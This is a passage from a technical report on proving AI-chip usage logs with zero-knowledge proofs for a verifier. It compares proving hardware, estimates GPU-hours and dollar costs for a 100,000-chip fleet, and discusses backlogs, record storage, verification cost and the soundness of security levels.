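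A short test would replace most of these assumptions with measurements. The Foundation proves blocks at two gas levels and divides the extra gas by the extra time, which removes much of the fixed overhead. An operator could do the same with batches of, say, 100 and 500 chips. If the smaller batch took 20 seconds and the larger took 60, each extra chip would add a tenth of a second, and one GPU would need 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours, for the whole fleet. The test should use real signatures, turn on zero knowledge and include the merging of proofs, because the Ethereum records leave it uncertain how each would affect proving a log.

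## Choosing the proving hardware

Most teams set their Ethereum proving records on gaming graphics cards. Ethproofs reports that over 90% of proving clusters use the RTX 5090. Ethproofs passed over data-center GPUs such as the H100 because they are expensive, hard to get and a poor fit for a network whose developers want people to prove blocks at home. Those objections don't apply to an operator of AI chips, which already owns thousands of data-center GPUs. The operator needs to know how well a prover runs on them, and whether an FPGA (a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure) or a purpose-built proof chip would improve on them enough to justify buying one.

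### The operations that fill a prover's time

In the four-record proof, the prover converted each column into a polynomial and evaluated it at extra points. Real provers do this with the number-theoretic transform (NTT), which saves work by sharing intermediate results. To evaluate the counter polynomial

c(X) = 52 + 19X + 96X² + 30X³

the prover splits it into even and odd powers, (52 + 96X²) + X · (19 + 30X²). The labels 1 and 96 have the same square, so the brackets have the same values at both, 51 and 49 modulo 97. One addition gives c(1) = 51 + 49 = 3, the first counter, and one subtraction gives c(96) = 51 − 49 = 2, the third. A table of 2²⁸ rows, enough for a day of the reference fleet, takes 28 such stages. Each stage does little arithmetic per value but has to pair up values from distant parts of memory. Computer Architecture Today accordingly describes memory bandwidth and data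 movement as major demands of STARK provers.

Pairing-based provers also perform multi-scalar multiplications (MSMs), which multiply curve points by numbers and add the results. To compute 3P + 5Q + 3R + 5S, for example, the prover first adds the points that share a multiplier, leaving 3(P + R) + 5(Q + S), which needs two multiplications instead of four. The reduction is much larger with millions of points. Most of the remaining work is point additions, each requiring about ten multiplications of numbers up to 381 bits long.

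Merkle hashing puts a few bytes through many rounds of arithmetic. Sumcheck reads a whole table, computes a few sums and halves the table for the next round.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured what limits each operation on an A100, an older NVIDIA data-center GPU. The last column gives memory traffic as a share of the fastest copying speed the paper measured.

| Operation | Main limit | Memory bandwidth used |
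|---|---|---|
| MSM | Arithmetic on large numbers | 15–23% |
| NTT | Scattered memory access | 26–39% |
| Sumcheck with simple equations | Integer arithmetic | 31–59% |
| Hashing with Poseidon2 | Integer arithmetic | – |
| Lookup arguments | Threads waiting for each other, and integer arithmetic | 0.8–5% |

Better software could improve on the NTT result, since a version with a more orderly data layout reached about 75% of the copying speed on the same card. *ZKProphet* (Verma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) had identified the GPU's integer units as the bottleneck, but Xia and colleagues found those units mostly idle during an NTT.

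The sumcheck result is compatible with *Need for zkSpeed* (2025), which presents a custom chip design on which memory bandwidth limits sumcheck. A chip designer can keep adding multipliers until the memory can't supply them, while a GPU has a fixed number of integer units. More complicated equations also make arithmetic more likely to be the bottleneck, since the prover does more work on each value it loads.

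An operator can't choose hardware by looking at one operation. *When Proofs Meet Hardware* (Mo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated NTT and sumcheck hardware with equal on-chip memory and bandwidth. Sumcheck was faster for equations with many multiplications, while NTTs were often faster for simple equations over medium-sized tables. A log check contains simple bit checks and, if the log uses Poseidon2, also fifth powers.

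Speeding up one operation leaves the others taking a larger share of the proving time. If an operation takes half of the proving time, even infinitely fast hardware for it would only double the overall speed. Xia and colleagues cite Chimera, a GPU system that made sumcheck eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. They also made four changes to an existing prover that should have sped it up, but the total time only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because some of the changes slowed it down.

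### What small fields and hash-based proofs changed

GPUs multiply 32-bit integers. To multiply two numbers from a 256-bit field, a GPU splits each into eight pieces and computes 64 products, then handles the carries and a modular reduction. A number from a 31-bit field fits in one piece, so multiplying two of them takes one product and a short reduction. A usage counter fits in one element of either field, so multiplying counters takes about 64 times less work in the smaller field.

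A 31-bit field is too small for the verifier's random challenges, because a cheating prover would have about a one in two billion chance of guessing one. *zkDuel* (Narang, Daftardar and Reagen, 2026) describes the usual solution of keeping the table in the small field and drawing the challenges from a larger field built on top of it. A challenge made of four 31-bit numbers has about 2¹²⁴ possible values. Only the steps that involve a challenge need the wider arithmetic.

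Hash-based proofs also eliminate MSMs, the operation that GPUs speed up most. In tests by Verma and colleagues with wide fields, an A40 GPU ran MSMs up to 800 times as fast as CPU software running on a server with two 64-core processors, but NTTs at most 51 times as fast. The processors used about 400 times as much energy as the GPU for the largest MSM, and about three times as much for NTTs.

This makes ordinary processors more competitive than they were a few years ago. BinarySpartan reached 255,000 SHA-256 hashes a second on a laptop processor without using its graphics unit. An operator with a dedicated circuit and one signature per chip per day might not need a GPU.

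The benefit of switching depends on the statement, however. Moving from elliptic curves to Plonky3 made VerfGraph's proofs of database queries about 32 times faster. Xia and colleagues made a similar switch for one block of a neural network and cut the proving time by only about a third. Commitments had taken at most 5.5% of the original proving time, so replacing them could not help much.

### Gaming cards and data-center GPUs

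A GPU consists of many identical units called streaming multiprocessors. Verma and colleagues found that one large-number multiplication took about 2,660 clock cycles on all eight NVIDIA models they tested, from the 2017 V100 to the H100. NVIDIA had focused its improvements on memory and on tensor cores, which this multiplication doesn't use. Most of the differences in speed therefore came from the number of multiprocessors.

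As a result, the L40S, a cheaper card, multiplied 1.5 times as fast as an H100, although the H100 is far better at training AI models. The L40S had 25% more multiprocessors than the H100 tested. Training clusters mostly use a larger H100, so the gap there should be smaller. The test included no GPUs from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, such as the RTX 5090.

Data-center GPUs do have more memory: an H100 has 80 gigabytes and an RTX 5090 has 32. Jolt needs 700 megabytes per million cycles, according to a16z crypto, so a segment could be 114 million cycles long on the H100 and 46 million on the RTX 5090. A day of the reference fleet's log would then take about 470 segments on the H100, compared with 1,200 on the RTX 5090, so there would be fewer proofs to merge.

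Too little memory can also make a proof impossible. Xia and colleagues proved one training step of a 13-billion-parameter model in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte A100. The step needed at least 45 gigabytes, so it would not have fit on the 40-gigabyte version. With a log, the operator can always avoid this problem by making the batches smaller.

### FPGAs and custom chips

FPGAs suit work that flows through a fixed sequence of steps, such as hashing. They also handle single bits efficiently, which helps with the binary fields that Binius and Hashcaster use. They are less suited to work that depends on memory access. Xia and colleagues describe a design by Hirner and colleagues for hash-based commitments, where the main obstacle was random memory access rather than arithmetic. Hirner and colleagues rearranged the computation to avoid random writes, which made proving a commitment up to 65 times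 faster than CPU software. In a complete proof system, the speedup was 3.85 times.

Papers on custom chips report much larger speedups, but the four below are simulated designs that nobody has manufactured.

| Design | Proof system | Speedup over a CPU | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoCap | Hash-based | 586 (32 cores) | 41 times PipeZK, an earlier chip design |
| UniZK | Hash-based | 97 | 46 times a GPU |
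| zkSpeed | HyperPlonk (sumcheck and curves) | 801 (32 cores) | – |
| zkPHIRE | HyperPlonk (sumcheck and curves) | 1,486 (32 threads) | 12 times zkSpeed |

*Need for zkSpeed* uses a typical method. It models the chip's running time with formulas and a simulator, generates circuits for the main components in an older 22-nanometer process, and scales the results to 7 nanometers. This is reasonable for comparing designs, but a manufactured chip may have a lower clock speed or problems the simulator left out.

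The speedups also depend heavily on the software used for comparison. PipeSC, another design in the survey by Xia and colleagues, runs sumcheck up to 2,756 times as fast as a common CPU library but only five times as fast as a well-optimized GPU program. *zkPHIRE* (Daftardar, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports that its sumcheck unit is about 70 times as fast as an A100, but a better GPU program would probably reduce that figure too.

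A faster proof system can matter more than a faster chip. In simulation, the zkPHIRE chip proves 4,096 hashes in 7.1 milliseconds, or about 576,000 a second, using Rescue, another hash function designed for proofs. Plonky3 proved 780,000 Poseidon2 hashes a second on four threads of a desktop processor. The comparison is inexact because the hash functions differ. zkPHIRE's proofs are also only 4 to 5 kilobytes, but a regulator doesn't need proofs that small. On these figures, an operator would gain no speed by waiting for the chip.

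zkPHIRE shows why specialization is risky. It would occupy 294 square millimeters and draw 202 watts, and 58% of its computing area is for MSMs, which a hash-based prover never performs. Ku, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZKPU* that earlier chip designs are also tied to particular number sizes, typically 256 to 768 bits for curves or 64 bits for hash-based systems. Their design joins 64-bit multipliers to handle any multiple of 64 bits, and they estimate that it runs complete applications about seven times as fast as earlier accelerators. Many of the fastest provers have since moved to 31-bit fields, which would leave much of each 64-bit multiplier unused.

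The company Cysic is developing a commercial proof chip. In April 2026 it released Venus, a version of the zkVM ZisK that plans all the steps of a proof in advance so that different processors spend less time waiting for each other. BlockEden.xyz's *Cysic Venus Open-Sources the ZK Proving Stack Making Ethereum Real-Time Verification Economical* (2026) reports a 9% speedup over ZisK and says that the same plan can run on FPGAs and, eventually, on Cysic's own chip.

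Cysic claims that the chip will handle 1.33 million Keccak hashes a second, and it estimates internally that one unit could replace about 50 GPUs. It is unclear from the claim whether the chip proves those hashes or only computes them, which a single processor core can do at the same rate. If the chip proves them, it would be about 44 times as fast as Hashcaster on four processor threads. An operator should leave such a chip out of its plans until someone outside the company has timed it on a complete proof.

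### Proving on the operator's own accelerators

In 2025, ZKsync's Airbender prover proved 8.5 million cycles per second on one H100, including the time to merge proofs. The table applies that rate to the reference fleet, using the earlier cycle estimates for a zkVM with precompiles for SHA-256 and ECDSA.

| Records | Signatures | GPU-hours a day | H100s needed, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a minute | One per chip per day | 1.8 | 1, for under two hours |
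| One a minute | One per chip per hour | 16 | 1 |
| One a minute | Every record | 920 | 38 |
| One a second | One per chip per day | 68 | 3 |
| One a second | Every record | 55,000 | 2,300 |

If the precompiles are several times slower than the estimate assumes, the numbers rise accordingly, but only the last case would use a noticeable part of the fleet. Even in that case, signing less often would save far more than buying special hardware.

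Proving takes so few GPUs that the operator can set aside one eight-GPU server for it, which is more than enough for every case in which the chips sign in batches. This is simpler than proving in idle moments between training steps, because a chip that is waiting for data usually still has a model in its memory, which leaves little room for a prover.

AI accelerators still run provers inefficiently, because most of an accelerator's arithmetic capacity is in its tensor cores. An A100 can issue at most 19 trillion integer instructions a second, according to Xia and colleagues, while its tensor cores are rated at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. TensorZKP, a research system in their survey, rewrites field arithmetic, sumcheck and data encoding as low-precision matrix multiplications. Its reported speedup is 36-fold over a GPU program that doesn't use the tensor cores. That speedup would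 be useful for per-second signatures, though existing zkVMs would need substantial changes to use this method.

The operator's own engineers could do some of this work. Many AI developers write GPU code in Triton, a Python-based language, instead of NVIDIA's lower-level CUDA. Narang and colleagues wrote the same sumcheck program in both. After they replaced one inefficient step, the median Triton version took at most 8% more GPU time than the CUDA version on both an A100 and an H100. But at 32 bits, starting each GPU task can take longer than the arithmetic.

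Operators that use Google's TPUs have more work to do. *Enabling AI ASICs for Zero Knowledge Proof* (Tong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that MSM and NTT programs designed for other hardware ran about 30 times slower when moved to a TPU. A TPU processes numbers in blocks of 1,024, so rearranging individual values is very slow. Multiplying large numbers is also slow, because each piece of the result depends on the carry from the previous one.

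The MORPH system avoids carries by storing each number as a set of remainders. For example, modulo 7, 11 and 13, 12 becomes (5, 1, 12) and 15 becomes (1, 4, 2). Multiplying each pair and reducing the result by the same modulus gives (5, 4, 11), which represents 180, and no position affects another. MORPH also arranges the data so that the TPU rarely has to move single values.

With these changes, an eight-chip TPU system reached up to 10 times the NTT throughput and 1.2 times the MSM throughput of earlier software on an NVIDIA V100. That is a modest result against a GPU from 2017, and it covers only two of a prover's operations. A 31-bit field would make the remainders unnecessary, but rearranging values would still be a problem. An operator with only TPUs would do better to buy a few GPUs or use the processors in its host servers.

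The GPUs that make the proof also generate usage records, which go into the next day's log. If the log records only tensor-core work, an ordinary prover barely appears in it. A prover that uses the tensor cores would count toward the limit, but its share would normally be tiny. The rules should not exempt proving, because an operator could then label a training run as proving.

### When the party being checked runs the prover

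A verifier doesn't have to trust or inspect the machine that made a proof. If the operator tampers with the GPU, or a memory error corrupts the calculation, the proof fails verification. The operator can run the verifier's check before sending a proof and redo any batch that fails. The verifier still has to trust the chips that write and sign the usage records.

The size of the operator's fleet does matter in one respect, because the Fiat–Shamir transform lets the operator attempt forgeries in private. If each of 100,000 GPUs made ten billion attempts a second, they would make about 3 × 10²² attempts in a year. The chance of success would be about one in 40 million against a proof with 100 security bits, but nearly 3% against one with 80. An operator with this much computing power should not be allowed to use the 80-bit setting.

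The log's secrecy depends on the machine that generates the proof, because the prover needs the whole log in readable form. Anyone who controls that machine can copy the records, and a faulty random number generator could make the proof itself leak them. This is a strong reason for the operator to use its own hardware. BlockEden.xyz describes markets such as Boundless, where GPU owners bid to make proofs for others. These markets work well for public blockchain data, but an operator that used one would reveal its log to the GPU owner who made the proof.

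Availability also depends on the operator, which can blame a late proof on a failed prover. That excuse is weak if the prover runs on ordinary GPUs, because the operator has thousands of replacements that can run the same software. The verifier would have a harder time telling whether a failure was real if the prover were a rare proof chip from a single supplier.

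## Estimating the cost for a fleet of 100,000 chips

Proving a day of per-minute records from the reference fleet should take a little over two GPU-hours and cost a few dollars if each chip signs once a day. If the chips sign every record and the zkVM has no precompiles, proving the same day's records would take about 20,700 GPU-hours and cost nearly $29,000. Nobody has run a proof over a log of this size, so both figures are estimates that combine speeds measured on smaller or different tasks.

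### Hashing at a million constraints a second

The simplest estimate covers only the 288 million daily hashes and uses the planning figures of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. They assume one million constraints per second per GPU and a price of $2 per GPU-hour. With one compression per hash, the sum is:

| Step | SHA-256 | Poseidon |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes a day | 288 million | 288 million |
| Constraints per hash | 7,500 | 75 |
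| Constraints a day | 2.16 trillion | 21.6 billion |
| GPU-seconds a day | 2.16 million | 21,600 |
| GPUs working all day | 25 | 0.25 |
| Cost a day | $1,200 | $12 |

With one record a second, everything grows 60-fold, to 1,500 GPUs for SHA-256 and 15 for Poseidon.

The arithmetic is right, but the SHA-256 column leaves out padding. With padding, a record fits in one SHA-256 block, but an inner node of the Merkle tree needs two. The tree therefore takes 144 + 2 · 144 = 432 million compressions, which raises the requirement to 37.5 GPUs. The hash-chain design needs about 144 million compressions, or 12.5 GPUs, because each link fits in one block and the fleet tree has only one leaf per signature. Poseidon2 takes in both child hashes at once, so its column doesn't change.

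Tables need padding too. A single table for the whole day would have 2²⁸ rows, almost half of them empty. Splitting the log into batches avoids this waste, because a batch of 728 chips has 1,048,320 records a day, which almost exactly fills a table of 2²⁰ rows.

Recursion adds as many as 580 million hashes a day with short segments and about 50 million with long ones. The prover can use Poseidon for these hashes even if the chips use a different hash function. At 75 constraints per hash, they take twelve hours of GPU time with short segments and one hour with long ones. Either adds little to the proving time for a SHA-256 log, but short segments would triple the total for a Poseidon log, from six hours to eighteen.

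### The same hashes at measured speeds

Measured provers are much faster than the assumed one million constraints a second.

| Prover and machine | Hash | Hashes a second | Time for 288 million | Speedup over the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate, one GPU | SHA-256 | 133 | 25 days | 1 |
| RISC Zero, RTX 5090, 2026 | SHA-256 | About 690 | 4.8 days | 5 |
| Stwo, 24-core server, 2025 | SHA-256 | 1,300 | 2.5 days | 10 |
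| BinarySpartan, laptop processor, 2026 | SHA-256 | 255,000 | 19 minutes | 1,900 |
| Assumed rate, one GPU | Poseidon | 13,300 | 6 hours | 1 |
| Plonky3, desktop processor, 2025 | Poseidon2 | 1.75–2 million | Under 3 minutes | 130–150 |

The RISC Zero figure is inferred from a benchmark of SLH-DSA, the hash-based signature standard. In April 2026, remix7531 proved SLH-DSA signature checks at 3.1 seconds each on an RTX 5090. With the standard's parameters, one check takes roughly 2,100 SHA-256 compressions, which gives a rate of about 690 compressions a second. The Stwo figure comes from Starknet, where proving a chain of 32,768 hashes took 25 seconds. Proving half as many took 20.6 seconds, so most of the time in both runs was fixed overhead, and the rate for a long log would probably be closer to 3,700 hashes a second. The Plonky3 rate, from the notes of *Beam call #2*, is for the whole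 processor, unlike the four-thread result used earlier.

The older assumption, from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, therefore overstates the cost of proving SHA-256 by a factor of 5 with a general zkVM and by nearly 2,000 with the fastest dedicated prover. They base their rate on systems like RISC Zero and warn that it may be too optimistic for their own task, which consists mostly of floating-point multiplications.

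### The whole statement in a zkVM

The hashes are only part of the statement, and an operator is likely to start with a zkVM. The earlier estimate for a zkVM allowed 4,000 cycles for a SHA-256 hash in software and assumed that a precompile saves 95% of that. Starknet's test allows a check of both numbers, because it hashes in a chain, just as the chips would. In software, SP1 and RISC Zero each took about 4,700 cycles per hash. The savings from precompiles varied widely:

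| zkVM | 32,768 hashes in software | With a SHA-256 precompile | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP1 | 1,699 seconds | 629 seconds | 63% |
| RISC Zero | 8,792 seconds | 1,443 seconds | 84% |
| OpenVM | 7,067 seconds | 389 seconds | 95% |

These are 2025 versions running without a GPU, so the savings may differ today. OpenVM supports the assumption and has the best published GPU speeds of any zkVM. An 18-fold speedup makes one OpenVM hash equivalent to about 260 ordinary cycles. Reading, checking and adding take another 40 cycles, and the record's share of a daily P-256 signature takes 135, so the total is 435 cycles per record, up from 375.

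The estimate for one day then runs as follows:

144 million records × 435 cycles = 63 billion cycles

63 billion cycles / 19.4 million cycles a second = 3,200 seconds, or 54 minutes

54 minutes × 2.6 for merging the proofs = 2.3 hours

Sun reported this speed in April 2026 for OpenVM on a single RTX 5090. The factor of 2.6 is how much merging slowed ZKsync's Airbender.

The factor of 2.6 comes from another system and may not apply here, but two independent checks support it. The first uses leanVM, which merges four proofs into one in 1.0 to 1.3 seconds on a laptop processor, according to leanEthereum. RISC Zero allows segments of up to 2²² cycles, about four million. At that length, the day's computation fills 15,000 segments, and merging their proofs four at a time means checking about 20,000 proofs in about 5,000 merges. This would take 1.4 to 1.8 hours on the laptop, compared with the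 1.4 hours that the factor of 2.6 adds.

The second check uses Ethereum blocks for comparison. According to Succinct's *FAQ*, an average block takes 300 to 500 million "prover gas units", the company's measure of proving work. If one unit is roughly one cycle, proving a day of the fleet's logs takes as much work as proving 125 to 210 blocks. The production version of OpenVM 2.0 takes 43 GPU-seconds per block, including merging, so the day's logs would take 1.5 to 2.5 GPU-hours.

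### Adding the signatures

The baseline assumes 100,000 signatures a day. The table shows how many machines would have to work all day on signature checks alone under each of the three logging designs. The two OpenVM rows exclude merging.

| Signature check | Time per check | One per chip per day | One per chip per hour | Every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, 1.5 million constraints at the assumed rate | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 | 42 | 2,500 |
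| P-256 in software, OpenVM, RTX 5090 | 0.2 seconds | 0.23 | 5.6 | 335 |
| P-256 with a precompile, OpenVM, RTX 5090 | 0.01 seconds | 0.012 | 0.28 | 17 |
| XMSS, leanVM, M4 Max laptop | 0.0008 seconds | 0.001 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| SLH-DSA, RISC Zero, RTX 5090 | 3.1 seconds | 3.6 | 86 | 5,200 |

Only the last two rows are direct measurements. The P-256 rows are estimates obtained by dividing Bak's 3.9 million cycles by OpenVM's speed, and the second also assumes that a precompile saves 95%.

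With precompiles and one signature per chip per day, checking signatures takes 17 minutes and hashing takes 32. The two take equal time at about two signatures per chip per day. With hourly signatures, checking them takes 6.7 hours, while hashing still takes about half an hour. If the chips sign every record, hashing makes up less than 1% of the work, so the choice of hash function for the log has little effect on the total.

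SLH-DSA is the most demanding option in the table. Its hashes have a precompile in RISC Zero, but each check needs thousands of hashes, and remix7531 points out that the rest of the check runs as ordinary instructions. The result is an upper bound for a general zkVM, and remix7531 expects a dedicated prover to be faster but cannot say by how much.

### Dollars and kilowatt-hours

Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX 5090 GPUs from $1.39/hr* also lists the same card at $0.69 an hour in its "community cloud". A chip operator would want the secure option at $1.39, since the prover sees the whole log. The baseline of 2.3 GPU-hours a day would then cost $3.20.

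The operator could also use its own data-center GPUs. Airbender reached 8.5 million cycles a second on an H100, and at that speed the day's proof would take two hours. An H100 rents for about $2.82 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, so the proof would cost about $6. Newer data-center chips are not necessarily a better buy. In remix7531's test, a B200 was only 1.3 times as fast as an RTX 5090, but it rents for $3.68 an hour, which is 2.6 times as much.

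Prices on proof markets already include merging, host machines and the provers' profit. Boundless reported a median price of $0.04 per billion cycles in early 2026, about 73% lower than at its launch. This is close to the rental estimate above, which works out at $0.05 per billion. Coinlive reported that an upgrade in May 2026 cut proving costs on Boundless by up to another 50% for some workloads, but gave no new price per cycle.

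The Succinct network is harder to budget for. Customers pay a base fee plus a price per prover gas unit, and provers set that price by bidding against each other. The fee and the price both vary with the market, and customers pay in the network's own token, PROVE, so the dollar cost also depends on the token's exchange rate. An operator can count the units in advance by running its program locally without proving it. Each request is limited to one trillion units and 24 hours. If a unit is about one cycle, the baseline fits easily within the unit limit, but the version without precompiles, at 1.07 trillion cycles, would need two requests.

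The next table applies these prices to the three logging designs. Renting 100,000 H100s at $2.82 an hour costs $6.8 million a day. The last column gives the cost on rented RTX 5090s as a share of that daily rent.

| Signatures | Precompiles | GPU-hours a day | Rented RTX 5090s | Boundless | Share of the fleet's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per chip per day | Yes | 2.3 | $3.20 | $5 | 0.00005% |
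| One per chip per day | No | 39 | $55 | $43 | 0.0008% |
| One per chip per hour | Yes | 19 | $26 | $23 | 0.0004% |
| One per chip per hour | No | 369 | $510 | $400 | 0.008% |
| Every record | Yes | 1,040 | $1,440 | $1,140 | 0.02% |
| Every record | No | 20,700 | $28,800 | $22,500 | 0.4% |

The Boundless column uses RISC Zero's figure of 770 cycles per hash in the rows with precompiles. Boundless's prices are a useful benchmark, but an operator would have to reveal its log to use the market. The workload in the last row would exceed the market's stated capacity of 400 trillion cycles a day, while the baseline would use 0.03% of it. Boundless estimates that proving everything on Base, a busy rollup, would cost about $750,000 a year, roughly 400 times what the fleet's baseline would cost there.

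For daily signatures, a reasonable range is therefore $1 to $60 a day. The low end assumes the cheapest cards and almost no time for merging, and the high end assumes no precompiles. Even $60 is less than 0.001% of the fleet's daily rental cost.

GPU rental prices have varied widely. The SemiAnalysis index for the H100 averaged $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023, and Tunguz (2026) reports that the premium for a B200 over the older H200 shrank to $0.28 an hour in November 2025 before widening again to $1.80. These changes hardly affect the share if the operator proves on its own chips, because the prover and the fleet have the same hourly price. The baseline uses about two of the fleet's 2.4 million GPU-hours a day.

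The energy estimate uses the formula that Ethproofs adopted for comparing provers, which multiplies the number of GPUs by their rated power and the proving time. For the baseline, that is 1 × 0.575 kilowatts × 2.3 hours = 1.3 kilowatt-hours, or about 13 cents of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The formula leaves out the host computer and cooling, and including them might double the figure. The fleet itself, at 700 watts per H100, uses 1.7 million kilowatt-hours a day before cooling.

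In practice, the operator would reserve hardware instead of paying for two hours a day. An eight-GPU H100 server costs $540 a day, or just under $200,000 a year. Its eight GPUs equal 0.008% of the fleet's chip count, and they can handle daily or hourly signatures with capacity to spare if the zkVM has precompiles. At this level of spending, the largest expense in the first year may well be a six-figure security audit.

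### Spare capacity and backlogs

Records arrive at a steady 1,667 a second, without the daily peaks of a consumer service. The prover's main peak comes when the chips sign, because if they all sign at midnight, there are 100,000 signatures to check at once. The operator can prove the hash chains during the day, leaving only the signature checks, which take about 45 minutes on one GPU, including merging. Failed batches also cause peaks, as do chips that reconnect after a network fault and upload hours of records at once.

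Outages need more capacity than peaks do. Suppose that proving one day of records takes w GPU-hours and the operator has g GPUs. Each day has 24g GPU-hours, of which new records use w, so 24g − w are left for old records. After a one-day outage,

days to catch up = w / (24g − w)

With hourly signatures, w is 18.8. A single GPU has 5.2 hours a day to spare and takes 3.6 days to catch up.

| Signatures, with precompiles | GPUs | Time to clear one day's backlog |
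|---|---|---|
| One per chip per day | 1 | 2.5 hours |
| One per chip per hour | 1 | 3.6 days |
| One per chip per hour | 2 | 15 hours |
| One per chip per hour | 8 | 2.6 hours |
| Every record | 44 | 52 days |
| Every record | 87 | 1 day |

The two rows for signing every record show why an operator shouldn't size its prover for the average load. Forty-four GPUs can keep up on a normal day but would take almost two months to recover from one bad day. If the rules require the operator to catch up within a day, it needs capacity for twice its average load. Hourly reporting is stricter still, because proving each hour of records takes 47 minutes on one GPU with merging, and a single failed run would miss the deadline. The operator therefore needs at least two GPUs. Merging should run on separate hardware to avoid missing deadlines as LambdaClass did.

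Renting extra GPUs after an outage may not be possible. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes on-demand capacity as sold out for every type of GPU, and the company's price history lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. The operator could instead move 100 of the fleet's own chips to proving, which would clear even the backlog in the table's "every record" rows within half a day.

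### Keeping records until they have a proof

Until the operator has proved a record, it must keep the record, the random padding that went into its hash, and the signature. Each record takes 28 bytes and its padding takes 15. At one record per chip per minute, the records and padding take 6.2 gigabytes a day, 190 gigabytes a month, and 2.3 terabytes a year. At one record per chip per second, they take 11 terabytes a month, which is a small amount for a data center.

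Signatures can take more space than the records. ECDSA signatures are 64 bytes each, so one per chip per day adds 6 megabytes a day across the fleet. The SLH-DSA signatures in remix7531's test are about 7.8 kilobytes each. They would add 0.8 gigabytes a day if each chip signed once a day, 19 gigabytes if it signed hourly, and 1.1 terabytes if it signed every record.

If the operator loses the records, it can't produce the proof. Under a rule that counts missing minutes as if the chips ran at full speed, a lost day would count against the limit as a full day of computing by the whole fleet. Keeping two encrypted copies in separate buildings reduces this risk and costs little compared with the harm from a loss. The operator should also keep the records and padding after the proof is done, because answering later questions about the same day requires both.

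### The verifier's cost

Checking a proof takes very little computation. In remix7531's test, verification took 12 to 15 milliseconds whether the proof covered one signature or 512. In Starknet's SHA-256 tests, OpenVM took at most 144 milliseconds, with no increase for longer hash chains. At 144 milliseconds per proof, a verifier could check a year of hourly proofs in about 21 minutes. OpenVM 2.0 proofs are under 300 kilobytes, so storing a year of them would take at most about 2.6 gigabytes if they were hourly, or 110 megabytes if they were daily.

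Merging the proofs keeps the verifier's work this small. Without merging, the operator would send a separate proof for every million cycles, or about 60,000 proofs a day. These would total 18 gigabytes, several times the size of the log, and take the verifier over two hours to check.

Treaty partners that want a shared public record could also have Ethereum check the proofs. Everyone would then see the same sequence of roots, which would expose a forked log. According to Sun, verifying a wrapped OpenVM proof on Ethereum uses 316,000 gas, about 0.5% of a block.

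The verifier's main expense is staff to review the program, keep the chip roster up to date and compare the reported usage with power meter readings. One full-time inspector would cost many times more than the baseline's GPU time, which comes to about $1,200 a year.

### The inputs that change the answer most

The table changes one input at a time from the baseline of 2.3 GPU-hours.

| Change | GPU-hours a day | Multiple of the baseline |
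|---|---|---|
| Chips sign every record | 1,040 | 450 |
| One record a second | 96 | 42 |
| SLH-DSA signatures, at RISC Zero's measured speed | 88 | 38 |
| No precompiles | 39 | 17 |
| Chips sign every hour | 19 | 8 |
| The signature precompile saves 63% instead of 95% | 6.9 | 3 |
| Log hashes take no time to prove | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Chips add up their own counters and sign one total a day | 0.7 | 0.3 |

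Some of these changes compound. Hourly signatures without precompiles take 160 times the baseline, for example.

The cost depends most on how often the chips sign, which the operator and verifier can agree on before anyone writes a circuit. Replacing SHA-256 with a proof-friendly hash would save only about 1.4 GPU-hours a day even if the new hash took no time to prove, although the choice of hash has attracted much more research than signing frequency.

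The least reliable number in the estimate is the time for a P-256 check with a precompile, because the assumed saving of 95% comes from a different operation, SHA-256. Savings in Oshitani's tests varied between operations by enough to make a P-256 check take fifteen times as long as assumed. The baseline would then rise from 2.3 to about 12 GPU-hours, which one card could still handle, but with hourly signatures the prover would need about 11 cards instead of one. An operator that plans to sign hourly should time a batch of real signature checks before ordering hardware.

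## Checking that the proof is sound and hides the data

The cost estimate assumes that the operator can't forge a proof and that the verifier can't recover the log from the proof. Using a well-known zkVM doesn't guarantee either. In late 2025, mathematicians disproved conjectures on which many fast provers had based their security levels. Researchers have also found bugs that would have let a dishonest operator prove a false total. In addition, many zkVM proofs don't hide their input. Most of the fixes take little extra computation, but the operator and the verifier have to ask for them.

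### Security levels and spot checks

With k security bits, an operator that tries T times to forge a proof has about a T / 2ᵏ chance of succeeding. At the reference fleet's 3 × 10²² tries a year, the chance of success within a year is about one in 2.5 million at 96 bits, one in 40 million at 100 bits (the earlier estimate), and one in 10¹⁶ at 128 bits. Starknet lists 96 bits for RISC Zero and 100 for SP1 and OpenVM. Those levels would be enough for most purposes if they were certain.

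In a hash-based proof, the security level depends largely on how many positions the verifier spot-checks and how likely each check is to catch an error. The four-record example extends each column from 4 values to 16, so its rate ρ, the original length divided by the extended length, is 1/4. An honest prover's 16 values all lie on one polynomial of degree below four. If a cheating prover's list differs from every such polynomial in at least a fraction θ of its positions, one random check misses the errors with probability at most 1 − θ, and s checks all miss them with probability at most (1 − θ)ˢ.

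A larger θ makes each check add more security, so developers want to use the largest value they can justify. The Ethereum Foundation's *soundcalc*, a program that calculates the security of zkVMs, uses two ranges of θ for which mathematicians have proofs. The table compares the upper ends of these ranges with the limit from the old conjecture for ρ = 1/4.

| Basis for the security level | Upper end of θ | Bits per check | Checks for 100 bits | Checks for 128 bits |
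|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven, unique decoding (at most one polynomial is that close to the list) | (1 − ρ)/2 = 0.375 | 0.68 | 148 | 189 |
| Proven, up to the Johnson bound | 1 − √ρ = 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 128 |
| Conjectured, up to capacity | 1 − ρ = 0.75 | 2 | 50 | 64 |

Capacity is the limit because some polynomial of degree below four passes through any four of the 16 values, so every list differs from the closest such polynomial in at most 12 places.

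The choice of θ affects only the analysis, not the software. A verifier that makes 50 checks has 100 bits of security under the conjecture but only 50 under the Johnson bound. A stated security level therefore means little unless the developer says which analysis it comes from.

### The refuted conjectures

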